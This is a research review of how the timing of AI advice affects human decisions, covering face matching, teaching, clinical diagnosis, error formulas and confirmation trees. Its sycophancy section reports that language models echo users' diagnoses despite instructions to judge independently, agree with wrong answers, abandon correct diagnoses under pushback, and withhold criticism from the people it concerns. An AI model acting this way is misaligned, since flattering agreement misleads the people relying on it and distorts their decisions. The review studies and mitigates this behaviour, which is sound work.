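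In another experiment, with 77 people, the AI's verdict was always on the screen, so it did not test having the person answer first. Participants could request only a percentage showing how similar the two faces were. They requested it for 12.6 percent of the pairs, and then followed the verdict less, whether it was right or wrong. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for the percentage because they already doubted the verdict.

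In the remaining experiment, each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer shown first, and 40 by answering first and then seeing the AI's answer only if it differed from their own. Accuracy was 92.3 percent with the AI's answer first and 93.2 percent with advice only on disagreement, both significantly better than without AI. The errors, scaled to 1,000 pairs, were as follows.

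| Errors per 1,000 pairs | AI-first | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person rejected its answer | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, person followed its answer | 21 | 9 |
| AI wrong, person had already made the same mistake and saw no advice | not applicable | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

When advice appeared on disagreement, people gave up 59 percent of their wrong answers if the AI correctly contradicted them, but only 16 percent of their right answers if it wrongly contradicted them. They were evidently comparing the advice with their own answers, not just defending those answers. They still kept 41 percent of their wrong answers after correct advice, which may be partly because they had already committed to them. They were most confident when they rejected wrong advice. When they switched to a correct answer, they were no more confident than when they made an error.

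Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. The results for advice on request are consistent with this, but the results in the table are not, because underreliance also fell there, from 56 to 40.

The fall in overreliance from 21 to 9 per 1,000 is also partly due to how the errors are counted. Under AI-first, the 21 errors include those of people who would have made the same mistake alone. When advice appeared only on disagreement, such people saw none, so their errors aren't counted as overreliance. If those errors are included, answers that repeated an AI mistake rose from 21 to 28 per 1,000. People were also significantly less accurate on the pairs the AI got wrong.

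Kokje and colleagues attribute that drop to the 19 shared mistakes. But people made those mistakes before seeing any advice, and AI-first produced barely more than 19. The additional errors under human-first came from the nine right answers that people abandoned when the AI contradicted them. In this experiment, showing advice only when the person and the AI disagreed led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In a study by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people's rearrest estimates also ended closer to the tool's under human-first. The face-matching figures for wrong advice are uncertain, however, because each participant saw only three AI errors in each arrangement.

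### Misleading and correct advice for trainee teachers

Answering first made a large difference in Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to work human-first, AI-first or without AI, and analyzed the answers of 218. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, participants chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

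Every participant with AI received six correct and six misleading recommendations, which GPT-4 had drafted and Yan had revised. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and proposed calling on students at random.

| | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: correct answers | 53.5% | 37.3% |
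| Misleading advice: copied both plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct advice: correct answers | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, the human-first group did about as well as people without AI, while the AI-first group did clearly worse. The human-first group did better at choosing both the plan and the reason. Both groups were overconfident, but average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17 percentage points in the human-first group and 32 in the AI-first group.

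When the AI's advice was correct, the order made no statistically significant difference, and both groups did better than people without AI. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 1.13, so the human-first group may still have done noticeably worse, or slightly better. That group did use the advice, replacing a wrong answer with the right one in 19.5 percent of the cases with correct advice.

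Human-first had an average advantage of 7.6 percentage points across all 12 scenarios, but half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. People would gain much less from answering first if the AI were rarely wrong. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and all participants saw the scenarios in the same order. Also, only the AI-first group was prompted to reread the scenario before giving a final answer.

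Answering first protected the trainee teachers but not the people matching faces, most likely because the face-matching AI's errors did little harm in the first place. A one-word verdict about two photographs is easy to check by looking at them. The teachers read a fluent argument about an ambiguous situation, which could change how they understood the problem. Buçinca and colleagues' participants also saw explanations, and wrong advice also did great harm there when it came first. But Agudo and colleagues detected no benefit from answering first in their criminal cases, where the AI gave only a rating, even though seeing its wrong ratings affected people's judgments.

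### Four ways to hold back the advice

These experiments used several designs that writers often group together. Only two of them, the compulsory first answer and advice on disagreement, make the person record a judgment.

| Design | Before the AI's answer appears | When it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory first answer | The person records an answer | On every case | Takes extra time on every case |
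| Advice on request | The person decides whether to ask | Only if the person asks | Confident mistakes go unchecked |
| Advice on disagreement | The person records an answer | Only if the two answers differ | Shared mistakes go unchecked |
| Enforced delay | The person waits | On every case, after a fixed time | The person may wait without thinking |

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice gives the fullest record. An employer can see how accurate people are on their own, how often the AI changes their minds, and whether those changes help. This design also has the best evidence of protection against misleading advice, which comes from Yan's experiment.

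When people get advice only on request, they don't have to commit to an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues mention that advice on request may also avoid the resistance that unsolicited advice can provoke when it contradicts what someone already thinks. But people have to know when they need help. A doctor who has overlooked a tumor behind the heart feels no doubt about the X-ray, so she has no reason to ask for advice.

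Showing the AI's answer only when it disagrees with the person would catch that tumor if the AI saw it, and it interrupts people less. In the face-matching experiment, the AI's answer appeared for about 15 percent of the pairs. For the rest, participants knew the rule and could infer that the AI agreed with them, and the shared answer was right about 98 percent of the time. Agreement would be much weaker evidence of a right answer if the AI were less accurate or tended to make the same mistakes as its users.

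An enforced delay makes people wait for the AI's input but doesn't require them to answer first. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form a view during the wait and then check the AI's explanation against it. Anyone who did so would have an unrecorded initial judgment, which might be easier to give up than a recorded one. But some people will spend the 30 seconds looking at something else. The researchers did not report the delay's results separately, so their experiment gives no direct evidence that waiting works as well as answering.

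Kokje and colleagues suggest holding back the AI's advice where errors are serious, as at passport control or in healthcare, and showing it at once where speed matters more. They also point out that when an AI is far more accurate than its users, rejecting correct advice is the bigger problem. These points conflict at passport control, because the stakes are high and face-matching software is often better than people. The choice there depends on how often officers catch the software's errors.

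In all of these experiments, the AI's answer was fixed in advance. Even the software that showed advice only when the participant disagreed with it used the participant's answer just to decide whether to show that advice. But people who have already worked out an answer may include it in their question to a chatbot, as Reif and colleagues would predict, and the chatbot can then adapt its advice to that answer.

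## What happens when the AI sees the person's answer first

When a doctor gives a chatbot her diagnosis along with the case, her diagnosis can influence the chatbot's reply, because it becomes part of the text from which the model generates that reply. The reply may then no longer be an independent second opinion. If the software is given only the film, the order of answers can affect only the doctor.

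Many people use chatbots this way. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany typically described working out their own diagnoses first and then asking a language model to check them.

A model's reply is less useful to a doctor if it depends on her own diagnosis, and she cannot tell from the reply whether it does. Suppose she is right 80 percent of the time, and a model that is given only the case agrees with 85 of every 100 correct diagnoses she makes and 10 of every 100 wrong ones. When it agrees, the chance that she is right rises from 80 to 97 percent. If the model is instead given her diagnosis too, and agrees with 95 of every 100 correct ones and 60 of every 100 wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance only to 86 percent. The model also contradicts only 40 of every 100 wrong diagnoses, down from 90.

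### A trial with 70 doctors

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 they had set up to work with doctors on diagnoses. In an earlier trial, doctors with an ordinary chatbot did not do significantly better than doctors without one, and did worse than the chatbot alone. Everett and colleagues wanted to see whether a more structured way of working would help.

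The 70 participants were licensed in the United States, and nearly all worked in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each answer came from.

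In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and saw its analysis before answering. In the human-first group, 43 doctors answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. They read the AI's analysis and either kept or revised their answers. The system could also produce a synthesis, a table that compared the doctor's diagnoses with the AI's and included criticisms of both.

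The AI-first group averaged 85 percent over 108 cases, and the human-first group averaged 82 percent over 146. Both scores were significantly higher than the 75 percent the human-first group scored on its initial answers, using conventional resources. But no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the human-first group's improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

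Overall, the AI-first doctors scored 3.0 points higher than the human-first doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which determine what happens to a patient, the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The human-first doctors did benefit from the AI on these items, with scores rising in 52 cases and falling in 12.

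The 8.9-point advantage is less certain than the interval suggests. Each doctor contributed several cases, and one doctor's cases tend to resemble each other. Everett and colleagues accounted for this in their main analysis, but not in the simple comparison of cases they used to test this advantage. They also describe the whole trial as exploratory. They planned it to detect a 10-point difference in overall score, so they could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points.

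The groups differed in more than the order. The synthesis appeared right after the AI's analysis in the human-first group, but was optional in the AI-first group. In about 10 percent of human-first cases, the system failed to show the synthesis. Six human-first doctors did not always follow the procedure, and some of them pasted in only the case, so the AI never saw their answers.

How close the doctors came to the AI's own performance is also unclear, because the paper gives three figures for the AI alone: 90 percent in the abstract, 87 percent in the results and a median of 89.5 percent in the discussion. The 87 is probably the average and the 90 the rounded median, in which case the doctors' averages should be compared with the 87. All three figures are based on only 30 AI answers, five for each case, and neither group of doctors scored above the lowest of them, 87 percent.

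### How often the AI repeated the doctors' diagnoses

The person running the sessions noticed that the AI's analyses in the human-first group seemed to follow what the doctors had written, even though the AI had been instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's input. Everett and colleagues examined a random sample of 58 analyses, 29 from each group, covering two of the six cases. They used GPT-4o, another language model, to check whether each of a doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list.

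The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time in the human-first group and 3 percent of the time in the AI-first group. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

The 3 percent estimates how often the AI would list all three of a doctor's diagnoses without having seen them. Everett and colleagues calculated it by comparing the AI's lists from the AI-first group with what human-first doctors had written about the same case. The AI-first doctors had no initial diagnoses to compare, because they answered after seeing the AI's analysis, so the figure does not measure how far they agreed with it. The contrast is between 14 of 29 analyses and 1 of 29. That is far too large to dismiss as chance, though it comes from only two cases.

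When the AI's five-place list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, only two places were left for ones she had not thought of, even though the list was partly meant to broaden her thinking. This might explain why the human-first group did worse on the final diagnosis. But the doctors may also have been reluctant to give up answers they had written down, as people were in earlier experiments with fixed advice. The trial cannot separate these explanations, partly because the researchers scored the AI's own analyses only in the AI-first group, so it is not known whether seeing the doctors' answers made the AI less accurate.

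The doctors had little reason to suspect a problem. In the human-first group, 97 percent agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses.

### Measuring sycophancy

Researchers had documented this tendency in language models well before the trial. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that early tests found larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and later tests found that assistants also deferred to users on factual questions and copied their mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement across seven model families. When users said they believed a wrong answer, the models agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates for individual families ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

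Such rates do not measure how much of the agreement is mistaken. *BASIL* (2025) notes that a user's statement can be valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, is surely evidence about what is wrong with her patient. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models adopted a false claim more readily when it seemed well supported or came from a source described as reliable. When a reliable source contradicted the user, the models sided with the source more often than with the user, which is hard to explain as flattery.

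Yet models also withhold criticism from the people it concerns. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had models judge people's conduct from their own accounts, first in an independent evaluation and then in a reply to the person. Models that had judged the person to be in the wrong often left this out of the reply.

Even a perfectly rational model would create a problem for a doctor who wants a second opinion if it saw her diagnosis first. Suppose it gives her diagnosis exactly the weight it deserves and shifts its answer partway toward hers. If she then weighs that answer against her own diagnosis, as she would a colleague's opinion, she counts her own judgment twice. She can end up too confident, even though her input may have made the model's answer more accurate.

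Models also appear to give contrary opinions more weight than they deserve. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told them what an adviser had answered and how accurate the adviser was. In the model they studied most closely, Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice lowered confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect. The prompt described the adviser as another language model, so sycophancy towards the user is an unlikely explanation.

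### Where the tendency comes from

The usual explanation is training on human preferences. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it on examples of good replies to instructions. People then compare pairs of replies, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Everett and colleagues explain their results this way. There is evidence that people do like agreement, as Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

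Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the explanation on three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every version. The rates below are averages over the three models.

| Test | Base model | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
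| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user when giving personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involved one model, OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples matters more than the preferences of the people who compare replies. This may not be true of larger commercial models, whose developers do not publish the intermediate versions that researchers would need to check.

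Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the dispute arose partly because researchers were measuring two behaviors at once. A model may defer to a claim in the prompt, as when the doctor sends her diagnosis along with the case, or it may give way when she objects to an answer it has already given.

They also separate how strongly a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The firmness is its lead, the logarithm of the probability of its own answer divided by that of the suggested one. The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks that lead:

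push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

If a model gives pneumonia a probability of 80 percent and heart failure 10 percent, pneumonia's lead is the natural log of their ratio, ln 8, or about 2.1. The model will switch to heart failure if the user's suggestion reduces that lead by 2.5, but not if it reduces it by 1.5. A trained model may therefore change its answers less often than its base model only because it starts with larger leads, even though the user's claim reduces them by just as much.

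Yao and colleagues studied 13 versions of open models and found that every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models also ranked sources as the trained models did, changing their answers more for a professor than for someone described as usually wrong. Giving way in conversation mostly appeared after further training. When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, base models largely kept it, while every trained version dropped it more often than its base model did.

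This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where base models gave way most. But Yang and colleagues' objections included arguments and citations, and base models are not built for conversation, so the models' results depend heavily on how researchers set up the exchange. The finding about claims in the prompt matters more for the human-first doctors, because they sent their answers along with the case. If this deference comes from learning to predict text, changing how people rate replies will not remove it.

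### How a model weights a prediction labeled as human

A person's answer does not always get extra weight. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, gave ChatGPT-4 two numerical predictions and asked it for a final one. They labeled each prediction as coming from a person or a machine learning algorithm, or left the source unknown, and varied which came first. In each round, the model also saw how far off both predictors had been in the last one. The weight of a prediction depended on how close the final answer came to it:

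weight of A = distance from B to the final answer / (distance from A + distance from B)

If the person predicts 40, the algorithm 60 and the model settles on 52, the person's weight is 8/20, or 40 percent.

Other things being equal, the human label lowered a prediction's weight by about 1.5 points compared with an unknown source, from a starting level of about 61. The algorithm label made no significant difference. When the two predictors differed in accuracy, the human label lowered the weight by 1.6 points if the less accurate predictor came first and by 2.5 points if it came second. Feng and colleagues conclude that disclosing who made a prediction lowers the weight of a person's prediction more when that prediction comes second, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between 1.6 and 2.5 could easily be due to chance.

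They also say that errors reduced the weight the model gave to a person more than the weight it gave to the algorithm, but their own estimates do not clearly support this. In the analysis that tests it, each additional unit of past error reduced the algorithm's weight slightly more than the person's. The only remaining effect is a small penalty for the human label in one older model.

That penalty is compatible with sycophancy because the person making the prediction was a third party, not the user. It suggests that a model does not favor an opinion just because a person holds it. The weight it gives an opinion depends on who holds it and how the prompt describes them.

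### Hiding the answer until the model has replied

The obvious remedy is to keep the doctor's answer out of the prompt until the model has given its own. Telling the model to ignore her answer would be easier, but that failed in the trial. Christian and Mazor (2026) show in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* that such instructions can also fail outside medicine.

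Researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes, and gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B both sides of each. The same account was labelled "my side" in one version and "their side" in another, with nothing else changed. Changing the label shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of siding with an account by 9.3 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. For Qwen, the shift was 16.1.

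Asking the models to ignore which side was the user's, or to imagine they didn't know, reduced GPT-4.1's bias but did not remove it. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other party. Qwen remained strongly biased under every instruction.

Christian and Mazor then gave a fresh copy of the model the same dispute with the parties named by random letters, so it could not favor the user. When the original model received this blind verdict, its bias shrank far more than under any instruction. Even so, GPT-4.1 followed the verdict only 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it did not. The doctor should therefore see the blind reply itself, not a version the model has rewritten after learning what she thinks.

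Hiding the person's answer from the AI protects only the AI's first reply. In *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven models diagnosed 1,035 written cases and then received a wrong diagnosis, with no new facts about the patient. When the wrong diagnosis came from "experienced clinicians", the models replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 4.3 to 37.3 percent of all cases, depending on the model. When it came from neighbors without medical training, the range was 1.2 to 5.6 percent.

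GPT-5-mini, for example, lost 116 correct diagnoses in this way after the clinicians' advice and 15 after the neighbors'. Most of the 116 replacements were the disease the clinicians had suggested. A model's agreement is therefore least informative when a doctor has told it her view and asked it to think again. The models in this experiment were fairly small or ran with little reasoning, and stronger ones may abandon fewer correct diagnoses.

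Letting an AI see its own earlier answer gives it some protection against opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues found that such advice changed Gemma's answer 39 percent of the time when the model could see that answer, and 85 percent of the time when it was hidden. But seeing the answer also made Gemma overconfident when it received no advice, so some of this resistance is the same tendency to stick with a first answer that people show.

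The doctor can save the model's first reply as the second opinion and treat later replies as discussion. She also has to keep her conclusion out of the case description, which should include the crackling she heard in the left lung but not her suspicion of pneumonia. The wording of a question can also reveal a suspected diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed chatbot answers for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when a patient's question assumed a diagnosis such as lymphoma, the models responded to that possibility without first asking about other symptoms.

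Sometimes the user's view can't be hidden, for instance because it is already in the conversation. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested a different kind of instruction, which had models work through what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, whereas telling them not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. They measured how far a model's agreement shifted when the wording leaned one way or the other, so the method might work less well when the user's view is an expert's diagnosis. The models Christian and Mazor tested were poor at predicting what they would have said without knowing the user's side.

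Permanently hiding the doctor's answer from the AI would waste what she knows. Fang and colleagues found that when one of five clinicians backed the correct diagnosis and four the wrong one, the models were 5.6 to 21.8 points more accurate than when they were given only the wrong one. The AI also needs the doctor's answer to combine it with its own. The system can still produce an independent answer if it analyzes the case in a separate request and saves the result before receiving the doctor's answer for comparison.

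Everett and colleagues intended the AI in their human-first group to give an independent second opinion, but the model received the doctors' answers in the same message as the case. Their trial therefore doesn't show whether AI-first would have kept its advantage on the final diagnosis and next steps if the second opinion had been independent.

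## Calculating which order gives the better decision

In several of the experiments so far, people followed the AI more often when its answer came first, whether it was right or wrong. Following it more often corrects some mistakes and adds others, so which order is more accurate depends on how many of each there are. Both can be counted with a formula from Berger and colleagues.

The formula applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film shows a fracture. The doctor's initial judgment is right with probability p, and the AI's answer is right with probability q. The hit rate, HR, is how often she ends up with the AI's answer when it is right and her own would have been wrong. The false alarm rate, FAR, is how often she ends up with it when it is wrong and her own would have been right. Her final accuracy is

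accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p)q × HR

Each term covers one way of reaching the right answer.

| Doctor's initial judgment | AI's answer | Share of cases | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | pq | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | p(1 − q) | 1 − FAR |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − p)q | HR |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0 |

Berger and colleagues assume that she never changes an answer the AI agrees with. Also, multiplying p by q is correct only if her mistakes are independent of the AI's, which is seldom quite true.

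The first two shares add up to p, so the formula can also be written as

accuracy = p + (1 − p)q × HR − p(1 − q) × FAR

The doctor's accuracy with the AI's advice is her own accuracy, plus the share of cases where the advice corrects her mistake, minus the share where it changes her right answer to a wrong one. If she never follows the AI, she scores p, and if she always does, she scores q. If she follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong, her score lies between p and q. She can therefore score higher than both p and q (complementarity) only if she follows right advice more often than wrong advice.

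### The break-even condition

Suppose that AI-first raises both HR and FAR. Berger and colleagues do not compare the two orders in this way, but it follows from their model that AI-first is more accurate if

(1 − p)q × rise in HR > p(1 − q) × rise in FAR

The left side is the extra mistakes corrected, and the right side is the extra right answers spoiled.

For human-first, this example uses an HR of 0.34 and an FAR of 0.20, the averages Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. These averages only roughly represent human-first, because some of the studies showed the AI's answer from the start. For AI-first, the example uses a hypothetical HR of 0.60 and FAR of 0.50.

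| | Doctor 75%, AI 85% | Doctor 85%, AI 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 21.25% of cases | 11.25% of cases |
| Only the doctor is right | 11.25% of cases | 21.25% of cases |
| Final accuracy, human-first | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| Final accuracy, AI-first | 82.1% | 81.1% |

When the AI is the better reader, AI-first corrects 55 more mistakes per 1,000 films than human-first does, but it also turns 34 more right answers into wrong ones. When the doctor is the better reader, AI-first corrects only 29 more mistakes and turns 64 more right answers into wrong ones.

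Even the better order can be less accurate than having the doctor or the AI decide alone. With the stronger AI, both orders give lower accuracy than the 85 percent the AI would reach by itself. With the weaker AI, the doctor scores slightly below her unaided 85 percent even when she decides first.

The condition is easier to apply using odds. AI-first gives the better decision if the AI's odds of being right, divided by the doctor's, are greater than the rise in FAR divided by the rise in HR. In this example, FAR rises by 0.30 and HR by 0.26, a ratio of 1.15. A doctor who is right 75 percent of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so the AI needs odds better than about 3.46 to 1, or an accuracy above 77.6 percent, for AI-first to give the better decision.

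If the order changes only one of the two rates, the better order doesn't depend on how accurate the doctor and the AI are. In Yan's study, trainee teachers copied misleading advice much more often under AI-first but used correct advice about equally well in either order, which favors human-first at any p and q. When people follow the AI more under human-first, as in one of the face-matching experiments, the condition applies with the two orders swapped.

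Two laboratory experiments with teams fit the condition. In *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams adopted an algorithm's advice more readily when they received it early, and this improved their predictions. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made their predictions worse. Early advice also led the teams to put less effort into making sense of the problem together, but this would change the formula's result only if it lowered p over time.

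A hospital that wants to use the condition has to measure the rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements into four outcomes, according to whether the AI was right and whether the person switched, and calculates HR and FAR as ratios of these counts. Small pilots are unreliable because only disagreements count. If the doctor is right on 75 percent of films and the AI on 85 percent, a pilot with 100 films has only about 11 where she is right and the AI is wrong, and the estimate of FAR depends entirely on those.

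### Discrimination and response bias

A doctor might have a low hit rate because she can't tell when the AI is right, or because she seldom changes her mind about anything. To separate these, Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. It converts the two rates into two other numbers:

discrimination d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

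response bias c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A doctor with a d′ of 0 follows right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher d′ means she is better at telling them apart. A positive c means she tends to reject advice, and a negative c means she tends to accept it.

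In the example, the human-first rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, while the AI-first rates give a d′ of 0.25 and a c of −0.13. The hypothetical AI-first doctor is therefore more willing to take advice but worse at judging it.

If her willingness to accept advice changed but d′ stayed at 0.43, HR would be 0.63 and FAR 0.46. Her accuracy would be 83.2 percent with the stronger AI and 82.2 percent with the weaker one, both about a point higher than before. With the weaker AI, human-first is still more accurate, at 84.6 percent. Better discrimination helps with any AI, because it raises HR and lowers FAR. More willingness to accept advice helps only if the AI is good enough, and showing the AI's answer earlier is more likely to change willingness than discrimination.

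Across the ten datasets, people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and accepted too little advice overall. Explanations from the AI did not consistently improve either problem. The model correctly predicted whether advice or independent judgments would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons, but this is a weaker test than it seems because Berger and colleagues estimated the rates from the same data.

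### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

The formula counts every error equally. A hospital that cares far more about missed tumors than false alarms should do the calculation separately for patients with and without tumors. Suppose the AI recognizes 85 percent of tumors and the doctor 75 percent, while the doctor correctly clears 85 percent of healthy patients and the AI 75 percent. One column of the earlier table then applies to patients with tumors and the other to healthy patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumor, AI-first finds about 2 more tumors and raises 31 more false alarms. AI-first is worth choosing only if missing a tumor is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

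Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, reach a different result about missed diagnoses. In their mathematical model, the first diagnosis anchors whoever comes second. Fewer diagnoses are missed when the specialist goes first than when the AI does, but there can be more false positives. This is partly because a specialist who has correctly ruled out a disease may defer to a mistaken AI if the patient already seemed likely to have the disease. Willingness to accept advice therefore depends on the patient's risk in their model, whereas the simpler formula uses one fixed rate for everyone.

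Dai and Singh conclude that AI-first suits low-risk patients, specialist-first suits high-risk ones, and for some patients in between it is best not to use AI at all, because anchoring cancels the value of its information. They also applied the model to data on glaucoma patients. When specialists missed many cases and missed diagnoses were costly, specialist-first with a highly sensitive AI reduced expected costs by 23 to 46 percent compared with AI-first. When missed diagnoses and false positives cost the same, expected costs were 23 to 45 percent lower with AI-first. These calculations assume that doctors anchor as the model supposes, so they show how much the costs of errors can matter but not what a clinic would save.

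### Independent answers and a second person

In both orders, the doctor must judge whether advice that contradicts her is right, and people do this badly. Berger and colleagues propose avoiding that judgment with a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, a second person judges the case and makes the final decision.

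If both people have accuracy p and all errors are independent, then

accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)q × p

This is the earlier formula with HR replaced by p and FAR by 1 − p, because the second doctor needs to read films well but doesn't need to judge advice. If doctors are 75 percent accurate and the AI is 85 percent accurate, the tree is 88.1 percent accurate. If doctors are 85 percent accurate and the AI is 75 percent accurate, the tree is 91.4 percent accurate. Both results are better than a doctor or the AI alone, and in both cases a second doctor has to read 32.5 percent of the films.

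Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos, judging news headlines and predicting rearrest. For every possible pair of people who had answered without AI, they calculated the decision the tree would have produced. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.73 to 5.27.

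The gain comes from how the tree resolves disagreements. In 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person wrong. People with advice switched to the right answer in about 7 of these, while the second person in the tree chose it in about 15. In another 13 cases, the AI was wrong and the person right. People with advice gave up their right answer in about 3 of these, and the second person sided with the AI in about 7. Compared with advice, the tree gained about 8 more right answers and lost about 4 more, for a net gain of about 4 per 100 cases. This rounded figure roughly matches the pooled gain, which comes from a fuller statistical model.

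The tree does about 12 points worse than advice when the AI is wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. The second person was right in 71 percent of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47 percent of those where it was wrong. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, these figures would be about the same. Evidently the cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people.

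*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to such shared errors, measured with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two parties agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Suppose kappa is 0.2 between the doctor and the AI and 0.4 between the two doctors. With doctors at 75 percent accuracy and the AI at 85 percent, the tree's accuracy drops from 88.1 to 81.9 percent. Using the same HR and FAR as before, AI-first would score 81.8 percent and human-first 79.5 percent. Even moderate overlap can therefore remove almost all of the tree's lead over AI-first.

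The same paper compared the tree with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, so an organization free to automate would have made more accurate decisions without people. The tree is most useful where the law or the public requires a person to approve each decision.

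Overlap also matters for advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence even though both rely partly on the same information, and who therefore counts the shared information twice. The AI's advice still helps when the overlap is small. When the overlap is larger, advice from a weak AI does harm and it is better to withhold it, but advice from a sufficiently capable AI is still worth showing.

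The tree is also less accurate when its human judges are weak. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the AI. With those accuracies, the formula predicts 69.5 percent accuracy for the tree. People did better than that in three conditions that showed them the AI's answer with either an explanation or the AI's accuracy. When Berger and colleagues grouped people by skill, the tree was 1 to 3 points worse than advice if the second person was from the least accurate third, and 6 to 17 points better if that person was from the most accurate third. A hospital using the tree should therefore assign its best readers to the disagreements.

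The second person also costs money. Disagreements required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, according to the paper's results, although its table of costs puts the lowest rate at 20 percent. People with advice had no second person to help them, so part of the tree's gain may come from the extra person and not from independence. A fairer test would also send some of the advised cases to a second person. The comparison also does not show how people would behave as tiebreakers. In the data they were only answering a question, but a doctor who knows that a colleague and the AI disagree might look harder, or try to guess which of them said what.

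### Choosing which cases a person should see

An AI that is right 85 percent of the time on average may be nearly certain about some films and close to guessing on others, so the best arrangement may differ between them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a method for deciding case by case whether to automate, and whether a person who decides should see the AI's assessment.

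The AI assigns each statement a probability x of being true. The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that 70 percent of the statements rated at 0.7 really are true. Accepting the AI's likelier answer is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the probability that a person who has seen x classifies the statement correctly. The rule is to automate if

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

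and otherwise to leave the decision to the person.

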